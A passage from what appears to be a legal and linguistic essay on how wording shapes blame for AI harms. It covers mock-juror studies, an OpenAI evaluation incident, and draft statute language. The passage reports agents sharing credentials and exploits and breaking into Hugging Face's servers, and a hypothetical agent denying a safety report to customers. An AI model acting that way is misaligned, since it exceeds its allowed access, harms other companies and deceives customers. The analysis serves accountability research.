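Nguyen, Xu and colleagues taught 199 Americans the basic tests for negligence, then asked each of them to act as a juror in two cases. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One participant assigned 65 per cent of the fault to an AI that had deleted business data, because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

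The researchers then told the participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Here is what could happen to the 15 per cent that several people had given an AI for leaking an author's manuscript:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the deployer takes the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If all three shares grow in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
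| One participant's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

In the last row, removing the AI reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed an AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. Some of that is because the remaining shares scale up when the AI is removed, as in the third row. After allowing for this, 26 of the 95 answers where the calculation was possible still shifted blame away from the deployer. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of these changes may be unrelated to its removal.

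The study is directly relevant to laws such as AB 316, which stop a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy but give jurors no guidance on whom to blame instead. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole award from either. This would help when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not in the 23 answers where it shifted only to the victim.

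*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that participants also wanted to punish the AI itself for offences, though they doubted that punishment would deter it or achieve retribution. They were unwilling to let an AI own the assets it would need to pay damages. If a legislature passed a law to punish AI, the law's own supporters would expect it to fail.

### From questionnaires to courtrooms

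None of these experiments tested judges or legislators, and even the mock jurors worked alone from short written stories. Real jurors hear witnesses and opposing lawyers, who can choose different verbs, and then they deliberate together. These differences might cancel out the effect of wording, or strengthen it if one side's phrase catches on.

A judge considered this question in *Jansson v. Bowen* (2008), where petitioners objected to the title of a California ballot measure, which began with "Eliminates right". The judge replied that there is "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". Fausey and Boroditsky's results cast doubt on that as a claim about psychology, though a transitive verb can also be the accurate choice.

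How readers assign blame matters less for legislators, because a duty imposed only on "an AI system" may bind nobody, even if every reader blames the company. Drafters should therefore choose the subject of each sentence carefully, even if Hou and colleagues are right that readers hardly notice it.

### "Rogue AI" and "human hubris"

People described the July break-in at Hugging Face in many competing ways. Fatimah (2026), headlined *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes Sam Altman's much plainer description: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." Some people rejected "rogue AI" in favour of "human hubris", according to Cohen and colleagues, who think both descriptions support liability.

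Journalists have criticised the versions that describe the AI system as the one acting. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) quotes a warning from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The column refers to "OpenAI's hack" of Hugging Face, which names the company but also suggests, without evidence, that OpenAI chose the target.

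In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the best case against the word "rogue". They argue that investigators should start with management's decisions, because those who start with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". The events at OpenAI are evidence of carelessness. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July an internal software tool was compromised at administrator level, and OpenAI resumed the tests just two days later.

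But the same article describes about 1,200 agents using that tool as a message board and "sharing discoveries, credentials, and exploits". Without words that present the agents as acting deliberately, the June alert was about unusual traffic on an internal network, and it is hard to see why a careful manager should have stopped the test. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, prefers even flatter wording, saying that the agents were "not properly restricted" rather than that they were "hacking". This identifies a failure by OpenAI but makes a break-in sound like a configuration error.

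| Description | Subject | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model "went rogue" | The model | Who set up the test and restarted it |
| "A significant security incident" | Nobody who did anything | That the models broke into another company |
| "Human hubris" | People in general | Which people, and what the models did |
| "OpenAI's hack" | The company | That no employee is known to have chosen the target |

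A fuller description needs both the company and its models as subjects: OpenAI restarted a hacking test two days after a serious security alert, and its models then used other people's credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers.

### Replacing the system in a draft

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) advises legislators to keep "decide" for people and institutions, and to name the developer, deployer or operator responsible for each task. A drafter can find the sentences that need this treatment by replacing the system first with "the company" and then with "the software". Unlike Ohm's replacement of an agent with an employee, these two show how much of a rule depends on imagining a mind. Here is an invented draft for the heater case:

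> (1) An AI agent must not deceive a customer about a safety risk.
> (2) If an AI agent decides to withhold a safety report from a customer, the deployer must tell the regulator within 72 hours.
> (3) A deployer is not liable if its AI agent disobeyed instructions.

| Clause | With "the company" | With "the software" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A defendant appears, but someone must prove that the company knew the statement was false | There is still no defendant, and "deceive" no longer has a clear meaning |
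| 2 | The duty shrinks to cases in which the company chose to withhold the report | "Decides" stops making sense, but a log can still show that the customer did not get the report |
| 3 | The defence disappears, because a company cannot disobey itself | The defence becomes an admission that the product malfunctioned |

Clause 3 is the most dangerous. It protects the retailer only while the agent looks like a separate person, and the same facts would help the customer in a claim about a defective product. If the drafter wants to protect careful companies, the clause should refer to reasonable care.

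The term "the company" can also leave out a possible defendant, so the drafter should repeat the exercise with "the developer", "the deployer" and "the user". For example, in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions, a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

After these checks, the draft might read:

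> A company that uses software to answer customers must take reasonable care to prevent the software from giving customers false information about safety risks. If the software retrieves a safety report and then outputs a message that no such report exists, the company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of when it knew or should have known that this had happened. It is no defence that the software departed from its instructions.

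The new version does not distinguish a single misreading from a habit of denying reports whenever a refund is at stake. The drafter could separate the two without restoring "deceive" by requiring the notice to state how many similar messages the company has found and whether they stop when the company removes the refund target.
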